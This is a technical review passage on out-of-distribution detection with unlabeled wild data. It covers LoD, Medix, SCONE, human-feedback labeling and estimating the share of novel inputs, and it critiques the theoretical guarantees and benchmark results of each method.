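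The loss of a wild input is then $\log(1 + P_{\text{in}}(x)/P_{\text{wild}}(x))$. At π = 0.1, this is 0.75 for an input that never occurs under $P_{\text{out}}$, 0.42 for one that is ten times as likely under $P_{\text{out}}$ as under $P_{\text{in}}$, and 0 for one that never occurs under $P_{\text{in}}$. Sorting by loss therefore gives the same order as sorting by the likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and AdaDetect ranks inputs in essentially the same order.

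SAL assumes that unknown inputs have large gradients pointing in a common direction, while LoD assumes only that a network can learn to distinguish unknown inputs from the labeled ones. LoD can therefore detect an outlier that the original classifier labels with full confidence. But, like the 2010 rule, it would flag familiar photographs as unknown if they were blurred and the labeled ones were not.

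A network that memorized every wild image would give all of them a loss near zero. Averaging over all of training reduces this risk, because the early epochs count as much as the late ones. Memorization does not seem to have hurt in the experiments. Training for 500 epochs instead of 100 lowered FPR95 on Textures from 4.79% to 3.60%, although classification accuracy fell by a point.

### What LoD's guarantee covers

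Proposition 1 in *LoD* concerns a much simpler problem, with two bell-shaped classes, a linear classifier and labels that are wrong with a probability below one half. Early in training, with high probability,

$$\bar\ell_{\text{in}} - \bar\ell_{\text{out}} \ge 1 - 2e^{-\theta^\top v + \frac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\sigma^2} - O\!\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the average losses of familiar and unknown wild inputs. θ holds the weights, $v$ is the unit vector pointing from the origin to the center of one class, σ is the spread of each class, $R$ is the largest possible loss and $m$ is the number of wild inputs. The proof relies on an earlier result in which the weights move by at most 1 in the early phase. If they start at zero, the guaranteed gap is at most 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26, and it is positive only if $\theta^\top v$ exceeds 0.69. A gap between two averages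 doesn't limit how many individual inputs are put in the wrong cluster.

The condition on wrong labels fits the method poorly. At π = 0.1, 90% of the inputs labeled K+1 are familiar. Geng and colleagues argue that using three labeled images for every wild one in each batch solves this by keeping wrong labels below a quarter of the total. But when they used one labeled image for every six wild ones, about 77% of all labels were wrong, and LoD still had an FPR95 of 8.88% on Textures, compared with 27.89% for OE. The ratio argument better explains this result because it doesn't depend on the share of wrong labels.

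### The hidden threshold in K-means

K-means sets a threshold halfway between the two cluster centers, and the threshold's position depends on π. But Geng and colleagues present K-means as a way to avoid choosing a threshold, which they consider difficult without pure outliers.

Suppose every unknown input has an average loss of zero, and the losses of familiar inputs follow a bell curve whose mean is five standard deviations above zero, so the two groups barely overlap. At π = 0.1, K-means separates them well and picks under 1% of the familiar inputs as candidates. At π = 0.01, it picks about 46% of the familiar inputs, and about 98% of its candidates are familiar. This happens because K-means minimizes the total squared distance to the centers, and splitting the large familiar group in two now reduces that total more than isolating the small unknown group does. SAL's threshold would pick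 only about 5% of the familiar inputs.

Real losses may be distributed differently, but K-means returns two clusters even when the pool contains no unknown inputs. All published LoD experiments use π of at least 0.1.

### Medix: medians instead of averages

Like SAL, *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) starts from gradients. It uses the same reference gradient and computes each wild input's gradient under the predicted label. It then looks for the wild inputs that pull the middle of the pool's gradients away from the reference gradient.

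1. For each weight in the network's penultimate layer, take the median of the wild gradients. These medians form one vector.
2. Measure the distance between this vector and the reference gradient.
3. For each wild input, compute how much the distance would fall if that input left the pool.
4. Move the k inputs with the largest drops to the candidate set.
5. Repeat with the remaining pool until the largest drop is smaller than a tolerance ε, or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

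Medix assumes that unknown inputs shift the pool's median gradient. Abbas and colleagues tested this by adding images of house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the shift grew steadily as they added more.

A median resists contamination because it depends on the order of the values, not their size. Suppose nine familiar inputs have gradients of −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to 0.4 for one weight, so the mean and median are both 0. Adding one unknown input with a gradient of 5 raises the mean to 0.5 but the median only to 0.05. If the unknown input's gradient is 50, the mean becomes 5 and the median is still 0.05. The protection ends when unknown inputs are in the majority. With ten unknown inputs at 5, the median becomes 5.

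The same property limits Medix as a filter. In the example with one unknown input, removing that input brings the median back to 0, but so does removing the familiar input at 0.4 or the one at 0.1. Removing any input above the median has the same effect, so an input's score depends only on which side of the median it falls on for each weight. Medix can pick out unknown inputs only because the layer has many weights and an unknown input may be on the far side for many of them. Ignoring distance from the median prevents a few hard familiar photographs with very long gradients from dominating the filter, as they can in SAL, but it also discards the length of the gradients, which is much of SAL's signal.

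Abbas and colleagues found that their median identified more unknown inputs than the geometric median, another robust estimate of the center, but they do not report a comparison with the plain mean. With a mean, the score in step 3 would be roughly the projection of an input's gradient onto the line from the reference to the wild average, which is close to what SAL computes.

The number of inputs removed per round, k, matters more than the tolerance suggests. Abbas and colleagues chose k from 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000. A pool with 25,000 familiar images contains about 2,800 unknown ones at π = 0.1, so even the smallest k would make at least 1,200 familiar images candidates in the first round. Choosing k therefore amounts to guessing π. They chose k and ε to maximize detection performance, which requires known outliers. On house numbers, reducing k from 20,000 to 10,000 raised FPR95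 from 0.16% to 0.68%, a small absolute increase, but this is one of the easiest collections.

### Medix's guarantee

Abbas and colleagues prove bounds for an ideal filter that knows how many familiar inputs the pool holds, searches every subset of that size and keeps the one whose median is nearest the reference. With a large pool and well-separated gradients, the main terms are

$$\text{familiar inputs discarded} \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad \text{unknown inputs kept} \le \frac{1-\pi}{2\pi}$$

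for π up to 0.5. At π = 0.1 the limits are 11% and 450%, so the limit on unknown inputs says nothing. Both are below 100% only if π lies between one third and one half.

Even there, the bounds are no better than chance. A filter that kept the same number of inputs at random would discard a share π of the familiar ones and keep a share 1 − π of the unknown ones. At π = 0.4, that is 40% and 60%, while the theorems' upper bounds are 67% and 75%. The bound on familiar inputs doesn't depend on the median. Each unknown input that the filter keeps takes the place of one familiar input, so the filter can't discard more familiar inputs than there are unknown ones. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems describe the ideal filter and that only experiments support the step-by-step version.

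They measured the filter's errors on simulated points, with the unknown group far from three familiar clusters. They report an error of 12.5%, but describe it once as the share of candidates that are familiar and once as the share of unknown points that the filter misses. On a similar simulation with a distant group, 6.4% of SAL's candidates were familiar.

### Weighting and resampling

A filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each wild input, and a wrong decision affects the detector for the rest of training. C-WOE (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a clustering method for "wild outlier exposure", instead gives each input a weight, higher for likely OOD inputs and lower for likely ID ones, and updates the weights during training.

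In the earlier OE example with π = 0.1, the pull toward the uniform prediction was 0.45 for familiar inputs and 0.05 for unknown ones. If the method gave every familiar input a weight of 0.1 and every unknown one a weight of 0.9, both pulls would be 0.045. With ten classes, the best prediction for a familiar input would then give the true class a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.72, and the useful pull on unknown inputs would hardly change. Updating the weights lets the method correct early mistakes, but it can also reinforce them, because a familiar image that the network has learned to be unsure about looks more like an outlier in the next round.

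Lan and colleagues report theoretical guarantees and better results than earlier methods on real and simulated benchmarks. The most important question is how the weights behave when π is small, because clustering then has to find a small group inside a large one, as in LoD.

Hu, Wang and Liu (2026), two of whom also worked on C-WOE, analyze the same problem under the name "wild OOD detection" and combine two methods. One re-estimates during training whether each input in the outlier set is ID or OOD. The other resamples the set to remove its ID part, using probabilities estimated from the known ID distribution.

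The mixture formula shows why resampling can work in principle. The probability that a wild input is unknown is

$$1 - (1-\pi)\,\frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{wild}}(x)}$$

If a learner keeps each wild input with this probability, the remaining inputs follow $P_{\text{out}}$ exactly. At π = 0.1, it would keep every input that never occurs among familiar ones, 53% of those that are ten times as likely under $P_{\text{out}}$ as among familiar inputs, and none of the purely familiar inputs, which never occur under $P_{\text{out}}$. Unlike a ranking, this calculation requires a value for π. If the learner guessed 0.2 when π is 0.1, it would keep a ninth of the purely familiar inputs, and these would make up about half of the resampled set. Hu and colleagues prove guarantees for both remedies and report that combining them outperforms earlier methods.

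### Results on the shared benchmark

The table gives average matched FPR95 on CIFAR-100, in percent, at three values of π.

| Method | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 18.89 | 14.26 | 7.10 |
| WOODS, as reported with LoD | 7.80 | 6.74 | 3.64 |
| SAL | 1.88 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Medix | – | 5.42 | – |
| LoD | 1.63 | 1.05 | 0.65 |

The SAL figures match those Du and colleagues published, so Geng and colleagues evidently copied them. The 7.80% for WOODS is again the WOODS-alt figure. The OE and WOODS results at π = 0.5 match those of Abbas and colleagues to the last digit, so the two groups did not run these baselines independently.

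LoD beats SAL by 0.25 points at π = 0.1, or about 2.5 unknown images in a thousand, and most of that lead comes from Textures. Du and colleagues report a variation of ±0.11 points for SAL's average, but Geng and colleagues don't report one for LoD. The lead grows to 1.1 points at π = 0.9 because LoD improves as unknown inputs become more common, while SAL hardly changes. The loss formula predicts this improvement, since the expected loss of a familiar wild input rises from 0.75 at π = 0.1 to 1.10 at π = 0.5 and 2.40 at π = 0.9, while the expected loss of a clearly unknown input stays at zero.

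Medix does worse than SAL. At π = 0.5, Medix misses 5.42% of unknown images and SAL misses 1.40%; on Places365, Medix misses 15.99% and SAL misses 1.27%. Abbas and colleagues claim that Medix "outperforms all the baselines", but their tables do not include SAL, although Medix uses SAL's detector training. Their main tables cover only π = 0.5, a much easier mixture than the default of 0.1.

One control in the Medix experiments helps explain SAL's success. Abbas and colleagues kept the detector training but replaced the median filter with a simple one that picks the wild inputs on which the classifier is least confident. FPR95 on Textures rose from 8.02% to 55.54%, compared with 22.86% for OE without any filter. As with SAL's GradNorm variant, the detector training did not make up for a bad filter. Neither the LoD nor the Medix experiments include this training on the unfiltered pool, so whether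 a filter is necessary at all remains open.

### Results where SAL had room to improve

Geng and colleagues also built tests whose known and unknown classes come from similar photographs. One takes six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. Two others, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, take four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown. The last takes 20 known and 180 unknown classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. These are still matched tests, because the wild pool contains other images of the same unknown classes. Geng and colleagues re-ran the baselines from their published code and averaged results over five random choices of classes. The table gives FPR95 in percent at π = 0.1.

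| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 30.83 | 11.40 | 22.21 | 82.30 | 36.69 |
| WOODS | 32.33 | 22.39 | 22.12 | 74.60 | 37.86 |
| SAL | 12.95 | 4.76 | 10.66 | 48.35 | 19.18 |
| LoD | 2.56 | 1.50 | 1.96 | 47.61 | 13.41 |

Here LoD's gain is large on three of the four tests. On CIFAR-10, it misses about a fifth as many unknown images as SAL. WOODS does slightly worse than OE on average, although it clearly beats OE on the shared benchmark.

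SAL's average barely changes with π, from 19.18% at π = 0.1 to 19.39% at π = 0.9, where nine in ten wild images are unknown. Familiar images among the candidates therefore can't be the main cause of its errors. A more likely cause is that its filter misses unknown images when the classifier is confident about them, which often happens when an unknown animal closely resembles a known one. LoD does not rely on the original classifier's confidence, and its average falls from 13.41% to 12.59% over the same range. Geng and colleagues may also have tuned LoD more carefully than the baselines, as researchers often do when testing their own method.

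On TinyImageNet, LoD's FPR95 is only 0.74 points lower than SAL's, and both miss nearly half of the unknown images. LoD's AUROC is clearly higher, at 91.55% against 86.71%, so it ranks the images better overall but rejects only slightly more unknown images at the usual threshold. Raising the share of unknown images, π, to 0.9 hardly helps, since LoD still misses 45.24% of them.

LoD also leads on unmatched tests. One test used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 25,000 of the 300K Random Images as the unknown part of the pool. The average FPR95 over the five usual collections was 5.67% for LoD, 8.08% for SAL and 9.76% for WOODS. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Geng and colleagues put a cropped version of TinyImageNet in the pool and tested on a resized version, where FPR95 was 23.54% for LoD and 43.11% for SAL. Cropped and resized versions of one collection differ only mildly, so this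 second test gives little evidence about entirely new kinds of input.

Medix has one comparable test, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the 300K Random Images in the pool and house numbers as the test outliers. Its FPR95 was 41.29%, against 68.80% to 69.81% for OE, the energy version of OE, and WOODS. Its AUROC was 87.25%, against 86.76% for WOODS, but that difference is within the reported variation. Medix had mixed results on larger images. With ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, as the known data and Textures as the outliers, Medix had a higher FPR95 than WOODS (7.53% against 5.43%).

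## SCONE: wild data in which known classes look different

WOODS, SAL and the filters that followed them assume that familiar wild inputs look just like the training data. In deployment they often don't. A camera may add noise, and a car in snow is still a car. SCONE, which Haoyue Bai, Gregory Canal and colleagues introduced in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, extends WOODS to this case. The name stands for "Semantic and Covariate Out-of-distribution LearNing via Energy Margins". SCONE treats wild data as a mixture of three distributions:

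$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{shifted}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the share of inputs from unknown classes, which earlier sections call π, and $\pi_c$ is the share of covariate-shifted inputs, which come from known classes under changed conditions. The classifier should still label the shifted inputs, and the detector should accept them.

### Why minimizing wild acceptance backfires

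The wild acceptance identity from 2010 now has a third term:

$$\text{wild acceptance rate} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)(1-\text{false alarm rate}) + \pi_c \times \text{shifted acceptance rate} + \pi_s \times \text{miss rate}$$

The limit on false alarms fixes only the first term, because the learner has no labeled examples of shifted inputs. The learner can therefore lower the total by rejecting shifted inputs instead of unknown ones, as in the earlier example of blurred photographs.

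The default shares in the SCONE experiments are $\pi_c$ = 0.5 and $\pi_s$ = 0.1. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a good detector that accepts 95% of shifted inputs and rejects every unknown one accepts 0.38 + 0.475, or 85.5%, of the wild data. A useless detector that rejects every shifted input and accepts every unknown one accepts 0.38 + 0.10, or 48%. The 2010 rule ranks the useless detector above the good one. It ranks a detector that rejects all shifted and unknown inputs, and so accepts only 38%, higher still.

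WOODS behaves much like the third detector. The SCONE researchers trained it on a pool of clean CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, and house numbers, in the shares above. It rejected 58.49% of a held-out sample of the pool. House numbers account for at most 10 of those percentage points. If it rejected 5% of the clean images, those account for another 2 points, so it must have rejected at least 93% of the noisy images.

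This also damages the classifier, because WOODS uses the same logits for both tasks. Rejecting an image means giving it positive energy, which requires every logit to be below zero. The wild term pushes down all ten logits of a noisy photograph, and no label keeps the correct one highest. A plain CIFAR-10 classifier labels 75.05% of the noisy test images correctly, compared with 52.76% after WOODS training on this pool and 37.61% after OE. Both methods stay nearly 95% accurate on clean images, so a developer who checked only clean data would not notice the loss.

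### The energy margin

SCONE changes one number in the WOODS objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(\tilde{x}_i)\le 0\}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{E_\theta(x_j)\ge\eta\}\le\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(x_j)\ne y_j\}\le\tau$$

The margin η is negative. The detector still rejects inputs with energy above zero, but at most a share α of the labeled inputs may have energy above η. With η = 0, SCONE would be identical to WOODS. It uses the same sigmoid losses, training loop and limits as WOODS.

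With η = −10, a clean photograph at an energy of −5 violates the constraint, although WOODS would accept it comfortably. To get below −10 with ten classes, its largest logit must be at least 7.7. The SCONE paper argues that a noisy version of the photograph has similar features, so a reasonably smooth network gives it similar logits. The wild term still pushes up the energy of the noisy image, but raising it above zero would require the network's output to change by more than 10 between two similar inputs. Because the margin is a constraint, the algorithm keeps increasing its weight until the network satisfies it, whereas the weight of the wild term is fixed.

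The margin also invalidates the 2010 guarantee. WOODS uses the same threshold to limit false alarms and to count wild inputs. SCONE limits false alarms at η but counts wild inputs at zero, so the false alarm rate at zero can be anywhere between 0 and α. The first term of the identity is then no longer constant, even if the pool contains no shifted inputs.

### What the theory covers

Proposition 3.1 in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* makes the smoothness argument precise for two classes. It assumes that

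- every shifted input lies within a distance δ, in a fixed feature space, of an ID input of the same class,
- the difference between the two logits, $\bar f$, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance,
- every ID input has the right label and an energy below η.

If $\eta < -\log 2 - \tfrac12 L\delta$, the classifier labels every shifted input correctly and the detector accepts it. The proof sets the two logits to $\bar f/2$ and $-\bar f/2$. If the energy is below η, $|\bar f|$ must be greater than $-2\eta - 2\log 2$, which is 18.6 for η = −10. Moving a distance δ changes $\bar f$ by at most $L\delta$, so in this example the prediction cannot flip if $L\delta$ is below 18.6.

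The detection part of the result is vacuous because a detector with its threshold at zero accepts every input, including unknown ones. With opposite logits, the energy is $-\log(e^{\bar f/2}+e^{-\bar f/2})$. The sum of exponentials is at least 2, so the energy is at most $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$.

The proposition treats $L$ as given, and its claim about classification depends on $L$. A network can satisfy a stricter margin by doubling all its logits, but this also doubles $L$, so predictions flip at the same distance as before. A real network can also add a constant to every logit, which lowers the energy without changing any prediction. The proof rules this out by requiring the two logits to be negatives of each other.

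The proof does not use the wild data either, so any classifier that meets the margin on its labeled data has the same guarantee.

The proposition depends mainly on the assumption about distance, and the SCONE researchers measure neither δ nor $L$. They support the assumption with a two-dimensional plot of the trained network's features, in which clean and noisy images overlap. But the plot shows features after SCONE training, and the proposition requires clean and noisy images to be close in feature space before training.

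### Accuracy gained and detection lost

The main experiments are matched tests on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, $\pi_c$ = 0.5 and $\pi_s$ = 0.1. (Two captions in the paper swap these shares, but the margin experiments repeat the same figures with the shares given here.) The table gives accuracy on noisy images and FPR95 on unknown ones, both in percent. The averages are over the five collections, and the plain classifier uses the energy score.

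| Unknown images | Plain, accuracy | Plain, FPR95 | WOODS, accuracy | WOODS, FPR95 | SCONE, accuracy | SCONE, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 75.05 | 35.59 | 52.76 | 2.11 | 84.69 | 10.86 |
| LSUN-Crop | 75.05 | 8.26 | 76.90 | 1.80 | 84.58 | 10.23 |
| LSUN-Resize | 75.05 | 27.58 | 78.75 | 0.60 | 80.31 | 0.87 |
| Textures | 75.05 | 52.79 | 83.14 | 39.10 | 85.56 | 37.15 |
| Places365 | 75.05 | 40.14 | 54.58 | 30.48 | 85.21 | 37.56 |
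| Average | 75.05 | 32.87 | 69.23 | 14.82 | 84.07 | 19.33 |

The headline gap in accuracy, 52.76% for WOODS against 84.69% for SCONE, is the largest of the five. On LSUN-Resize and Textures, SCONE's accuracy is less than 3 points higher than WOODS's. The noise is the same in every row, so the sharp drop in WOODS's accuracy depends on which unknown images are in the pool. The paper doesn't explain why.

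SCONE improves accuracy but detects unknown images less well than WOODS, missing 4.5 percentage points more of them on average. On LSUN-Crop it misses more than the plain energy score, which needs no wild data, and on Places365 it beats the energy score by less than 3 points. Detection worsens more on larger photographs. With a hundred ImageNet classes as the known data and plant photographs as the unknown, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.46% to 65.34% but also raised FPR95 from 10.50% to 27.13%.

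The margin controls this trade-off. The next table shows the house-number experiment, where accuracy on clean images stays between 94.6% and 95.0% throughout. The last column is the share of a held-out wild sample that the detector rejects.

| Margin η | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 | Wild data rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
| −1 | 55.55 | 2.56 | 57.53 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
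| −10 | 84.69 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy comes between margins of −2 and −10, and the researchers tried no values in between. Beyond −10, accuracy stops rising while the miss rate nearly doubles. The proposition does not predict this ceiling, but one would expect it if the network met stricter margins by scaling up its logits.

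The researchers choose η where the share of wild data that the detector rejects drops sharply, here at −10. The drop of 41 points must come mostly from noisy images, since images of unknown classes make up only 10% of the pool. But in a pool with $\pi_c$ = 0.05 and $\pi_s$ = 0.1, a drop of 5 points could equally mean that the detector had started to accept images of unknown classes. Even at η = −10, the detector rejects 17.30% of the pool, so at least 42% of its rejections are images of known classes.

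### Other mixtures and other kinds of shift

WOODS becomes less accurate on noisy images as the pool contains more of them. Its accuracy falls from 76.44% at $\pi_c$ = 0 to 65.55% at 0.2 and 52.76% at 0.5, then levels off. SCONE's accuracy rises from 78.27% at $\pi_c$ = 0.1 to 86.18% at 0.9, but its FPR95 is about 10% to 14% over that range, compared with about 2% for WOODS. At $\pi_c$ = 0.1, SCONE's accuracy is less than 5 points better than that of WOODS, while its FPR95 is 9 points worse. All of these runs keep $\pi_s$ at 0.1, so they don't show what happens when unknown inputs are rarer.

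Oddly, more unlabeled noisy images help SCONE's classifier, even though the wild term trains the model to reject them. One possible cause, which the experiments don't test, is batch normalization. It rescales the network's internal activations using averages over recent batches, and a pool full of noisy images would adapt those averages to noise. Training with the margin but without wild data would show how much of the gain comes from the margin.

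The researchers also tried 19 kinds of corruption with house numbers as the unknown images. Averaged over all of them, accuracy on corrupted images is 81.7% for WOODS and 90.3% for SCONE, but FPR95 also rises, from 1.6% to 7.6%. SCONE improves accuracy most when the corruption is severe. With frosted glass blur, WOODS reaches 38.22% and SCONE still only 69.32%, which suggests that these images lie too far from the originals for the margin to extend to them. With defocus blur, WOODS already labels 94.76% of the images correctly, and SCONE adds 0.1 points while raising FPR95 from 0.88% to 11.19%.

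A change of style is a harder test of the distance assumption. The PACS dataset contains images of the same classes in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. SCONE's accuracy averages 86.4% over the four styles, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training, but it is lower on sketches, at 77.3% compared with 79.1%.

### Rejected images that FPR95 doesn't count

The FPR95 threshold in these experiments depends only on clean test images, so accepting or rejecting noisy images doesn't affect the metric. The accuracy figures include correctly classified noisy images even if the detector rejects them. WOODS can therefore have an FPR95 of 2.11% while rejecting nearly all noisy images of known classes. For the same reason, the metrics don't capture part of SCONE's benefit. On defocus blur, its main effect may be that the detector now accepts the blurred images. Only the share of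 wild data rejected would show this, and the researchers report that share only for Gaussian noise.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a stricter test, full-spectrum OOD detection, which counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID, so rejecting them raises the false alarm rate. Detectors do much worse when both the familiar and the unknown images are corrupted. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tests standard scores with corrupted CIFAR-100 images among the familiar inputs and corrupted versions of five outlier collections as the unknown ones. The energy score misses 87.01% of the unknown images on average, with an AUROC of 61.20%.

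### Relaxing the distance assumption

Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, replace the fixed distance with a comparison of two link strengths. They link images in a network, with stronger links between images that random edits, such as crops and color changes, could turn into each other. In their example, the labeled data are sketches of angels and tigers, the shifted data are paintings of angels and tigers, and the unknown class is pandas. Let α be the strength of the link between images of the same class in different styles, and β the strength between different classes in the same style. (This α is unrelated to the limit on false alarms.) If $\tfrac98\alpha > \beta$, a classifier trained on the sketches labels all the paintings correctly. Otherwise the paintings of angels and tigers end up with identical features, so no classifier can separate them.

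The factor of 9/8 comes from the weights chosen for the example, which has only five kinds of image. But the condition is more natural than SCONE's, because it allows a painting to be far from every sketch as long as class matters more than style. It also shows that unlabeled data cannot help when all the paintings resemble each other more than they resemble anything in the training set.

Wang and Li train a network from scratch for 1,000 epochs on labeled and wild images together, fine-tune it on the labels, and score each input by its distance to the nearest labeled examples. Their average FPR95 over five collections is 8.34 points lower than SCONE's. On Textures, their FPR95 is 12.05%, compared with 37.15% for SCONE, but their accuracy on noisy images is also lower, at 81.40% compared with 85.56%, and accuracy on clean images is 1 to 2 points lower. SCONE only fine-tunes an existing classifier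 for 100 epochs, so the comparison also reflects much longer training and a different score.

*Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested SCONE on known data that change over time. In one sequence the known data were CIFAR-10 and then three other ten-class photograph collections, with a new source of unknown images at each step. SCONE's miss rate rose sharply after the first step, and its accuracy fell. The paper's extension of SCONE penalizes changes in the network's confidence from one step to the next. It made no difference on this sequence, where the data change abruptly. When the data changed gradually, as in a century of school yearbook portraits, it improved accuracy on noisy images, but its detection results were mixed.

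Temp-SCONE's penalty uses the shifted images as a separate set. A deployer with an unlabeled mixture doesn't know which inputs are shifted, so Temp-SCONE requires information that SCONE was designed to work without.

### Asking people to label a few wild inputs

The third term of the identity is a problem only because nobody knows which rejected inputs are shifted and which are unknown. A person can often tell at a glance. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on SCONE, ask people to label a small part of the pool.

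1. Score every wild input with SAL's gradient score.
2. Give the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs to a person, who assigns each to a known class or marks it as belonging to none.
3. Train the classifier on the original labeled data plus the shifted inputs that the person has labeled.
4. At the same time, train a detector to separate the original data from the inputs marked as unknown.

With Textures as the unknown images, this method classifies 90.31% of noisy images correctly and has an FPR95 of 4.91%, compared with 85.56% and 37.15% for SCONE. More labels improve performance, but with diminishing returns.

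| Labels | How inputs were chosen | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest gradient score | 86.62 | 22.16 |
| 100 | Near the ID boundary | 85.12 | 41.72 |
| 500 | Highest gradient score | 89.96 | 7.50 |
| 1,000 | Highest gradient score | 90.31 | 4.91 |
| 1,000 | At random | 89.22 | 9.45 |
| 1,000 | Energy score | 88.75 | 10.89 |
| 2,000 | Highest gradient score | 91.09 | 3.60 |

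Labeling randomly chosen images already gives 27.7 points of the 32.2-point improvement in FPR95 over SCONE, so most of the gain comes from having labels and from replacing the energy threshold with a separately trained detector. Choosing images by energy is worse than choosing them at random. The gradient score should matter more when unknown inputs are rare, because 1,000 random labels would include about 100 unknown images at $\pi_s$ = 0.1 but only 10 at $\pi_s$ = 0.01.

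Of the 100 inputs with the highest gradient scores, 43 were textures, 57 were noisy images of known classes and none were clean. The score separates clean images from everything else very well, but it can't distinguish noisy images of known classes from images of new classes. SAL's filter would treat all 100 as candidate outliers, and its detector would learn to reject noisy photographs, just as WOODS does. Only 6 of the 100 inputs near the boundary were textures, so those inputs were a poor choice.

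Bai and colleagues also prove a bound on the classifier's loss on shifted inputs. As printed, the bound includes twice the largest possible loss, so it is always true and gives no information. It doesn't cover the detector.

Other researchers use the labels differently. In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) label inputs from the region where shifted and unknown inputs are about equally common, because labels are most informative there. They call this the maximum disambiguation region. With a few hundred labels, they report clearly better classification and detection than methods without human help. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) leave the detector's score unchanged and use human feedback to set its threshold. They point out that the usual 95% threshold can lead to miss rates of 60% to 96%.

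## Estimating the unknown share of novel inputs

In the benchmark experiments so far, the researchers mixed the wild pool themselves, so they knew π, the share of novel inputs, but a deployer does not. WOODS and SAL don't need π because they set their limits on ID data. Other calculations do need it, and it cannot always be determined from the wild data.

### What depends on π

Suppose a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% rejects 1,250 of 10,000 wild inputs. If π, the share of novel inputs, is 0.1, then 9,000 inputs are familiar, so about 450 of the rejections are false alarms and 800 are correct. If π is 0.2, about 400 are false alarms and 850 are correct. The share of rejections that are correct is 64% in the first case and 68% in the second, so a rough value of π is enough to estimate it. The number of novel inputs the detector missed is much more sensitive to π, at about 200 if π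 is 0.1 and 1,150 if π is 0.2.

Filters depend on π too, as with Medix's k and the resampling method. A good estimate would also fix LoD's weakness at small π, because the filter could keep the share π of the pool with the lowest loss instead of splitting the pool with K-means. π also appears in the formulas for unbiased risk, which estimate a detector's error from labeled and wild inputs alone.

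### Why the wild data may not determine π

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the share π of unknown inputs in the wild data is 0.1 and these inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, then 90% of the wild data fall in the first interval and 10% in the second. If π is instead 0.2 and the unknown inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the first interval gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 of the wild data and the second gets 0.1. The wild data have the same distribution in both cases, so a learner cannot distinguish them however much wild data it has.

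A detector that rejects everything above 1 has no false alarms in either world. It misses no unknown inputs in the first world and half of them in the second. In both worlds it is still the best detector without false alarms, which is why ranking inputs does not require knowing π.

Blanchard and colleagues show that the ambiguity is general, because moving some familiar inputs into the unknown group and raising π to match leaves the wild data unchanged. In the extreme case, π is 1 and $P_{\text{out}}$ is $P_{\text{wild}}$. Irreducibility removes the ambiguity by requiring that $P_{\text{out}}$ not be a mixture of $P_{\text{in}}$ and some other distribution. The second world violates this condition because half of its unknown inputs follow $P_{\text{in}}$.

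Without irreducibility, a learner can still estimate the smallest π that is compatible with the data:

$$\pi_{\min} = 1 - \inf_S \frac{P_{\text{wild}}(S)}{P_{\text{in}}(S)} = \pi\,(1-\kappa), \qquad \kappa = \inf_S \frac{P_{\text{out}}(S)}{P_{\text{in}}(S)}$$

Here $S$ ranges over all sets of inputs that have positive probability under the familiar distribution. In both worlds, the ratio of wild to familiar probability is lowest on the first interval, where it is 0.9, so $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.1. Irreducibility means that κ is zero, in which case $\pi_{\min}$ equals π.

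The condition is that unknown inputs almost never resemble some kind of familiar input. The stuck sensor in the earlier example meets it because, although all its readings lie where normal readings are common, it almost never gives a reading of 3, as normal sensors sometimes do. Suppose instead that a faulty sensor gives readings around zero with a standard deviation of 2, compared with 1 for a normal sensor. The ratio of its density to the normal density is lowest at zero, where it is 0.5, so κ is 0.5. If 20% of the sensors were faulty, the data would support an estimate of only 10%. For photographs, the condition seems easy to meet when the unknown classes are distinct, since some otter pictures could hardly show anything else.

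The labeled ID set may also contain novel inputs. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) study neutron detectors, which also pick up background gamma rays, so pure samples of either particle are very hard to get. They prove that the two true distributions and both contamination shares are identifiable if the shares sum to less than 1 and neither distribution can be written as a mixture that includes the other. If 2% of a labeled ID set were novel and a detector flagged 80% of novel inputs, a measured false alarm rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.5%.

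### Lower bounds without upper bounds

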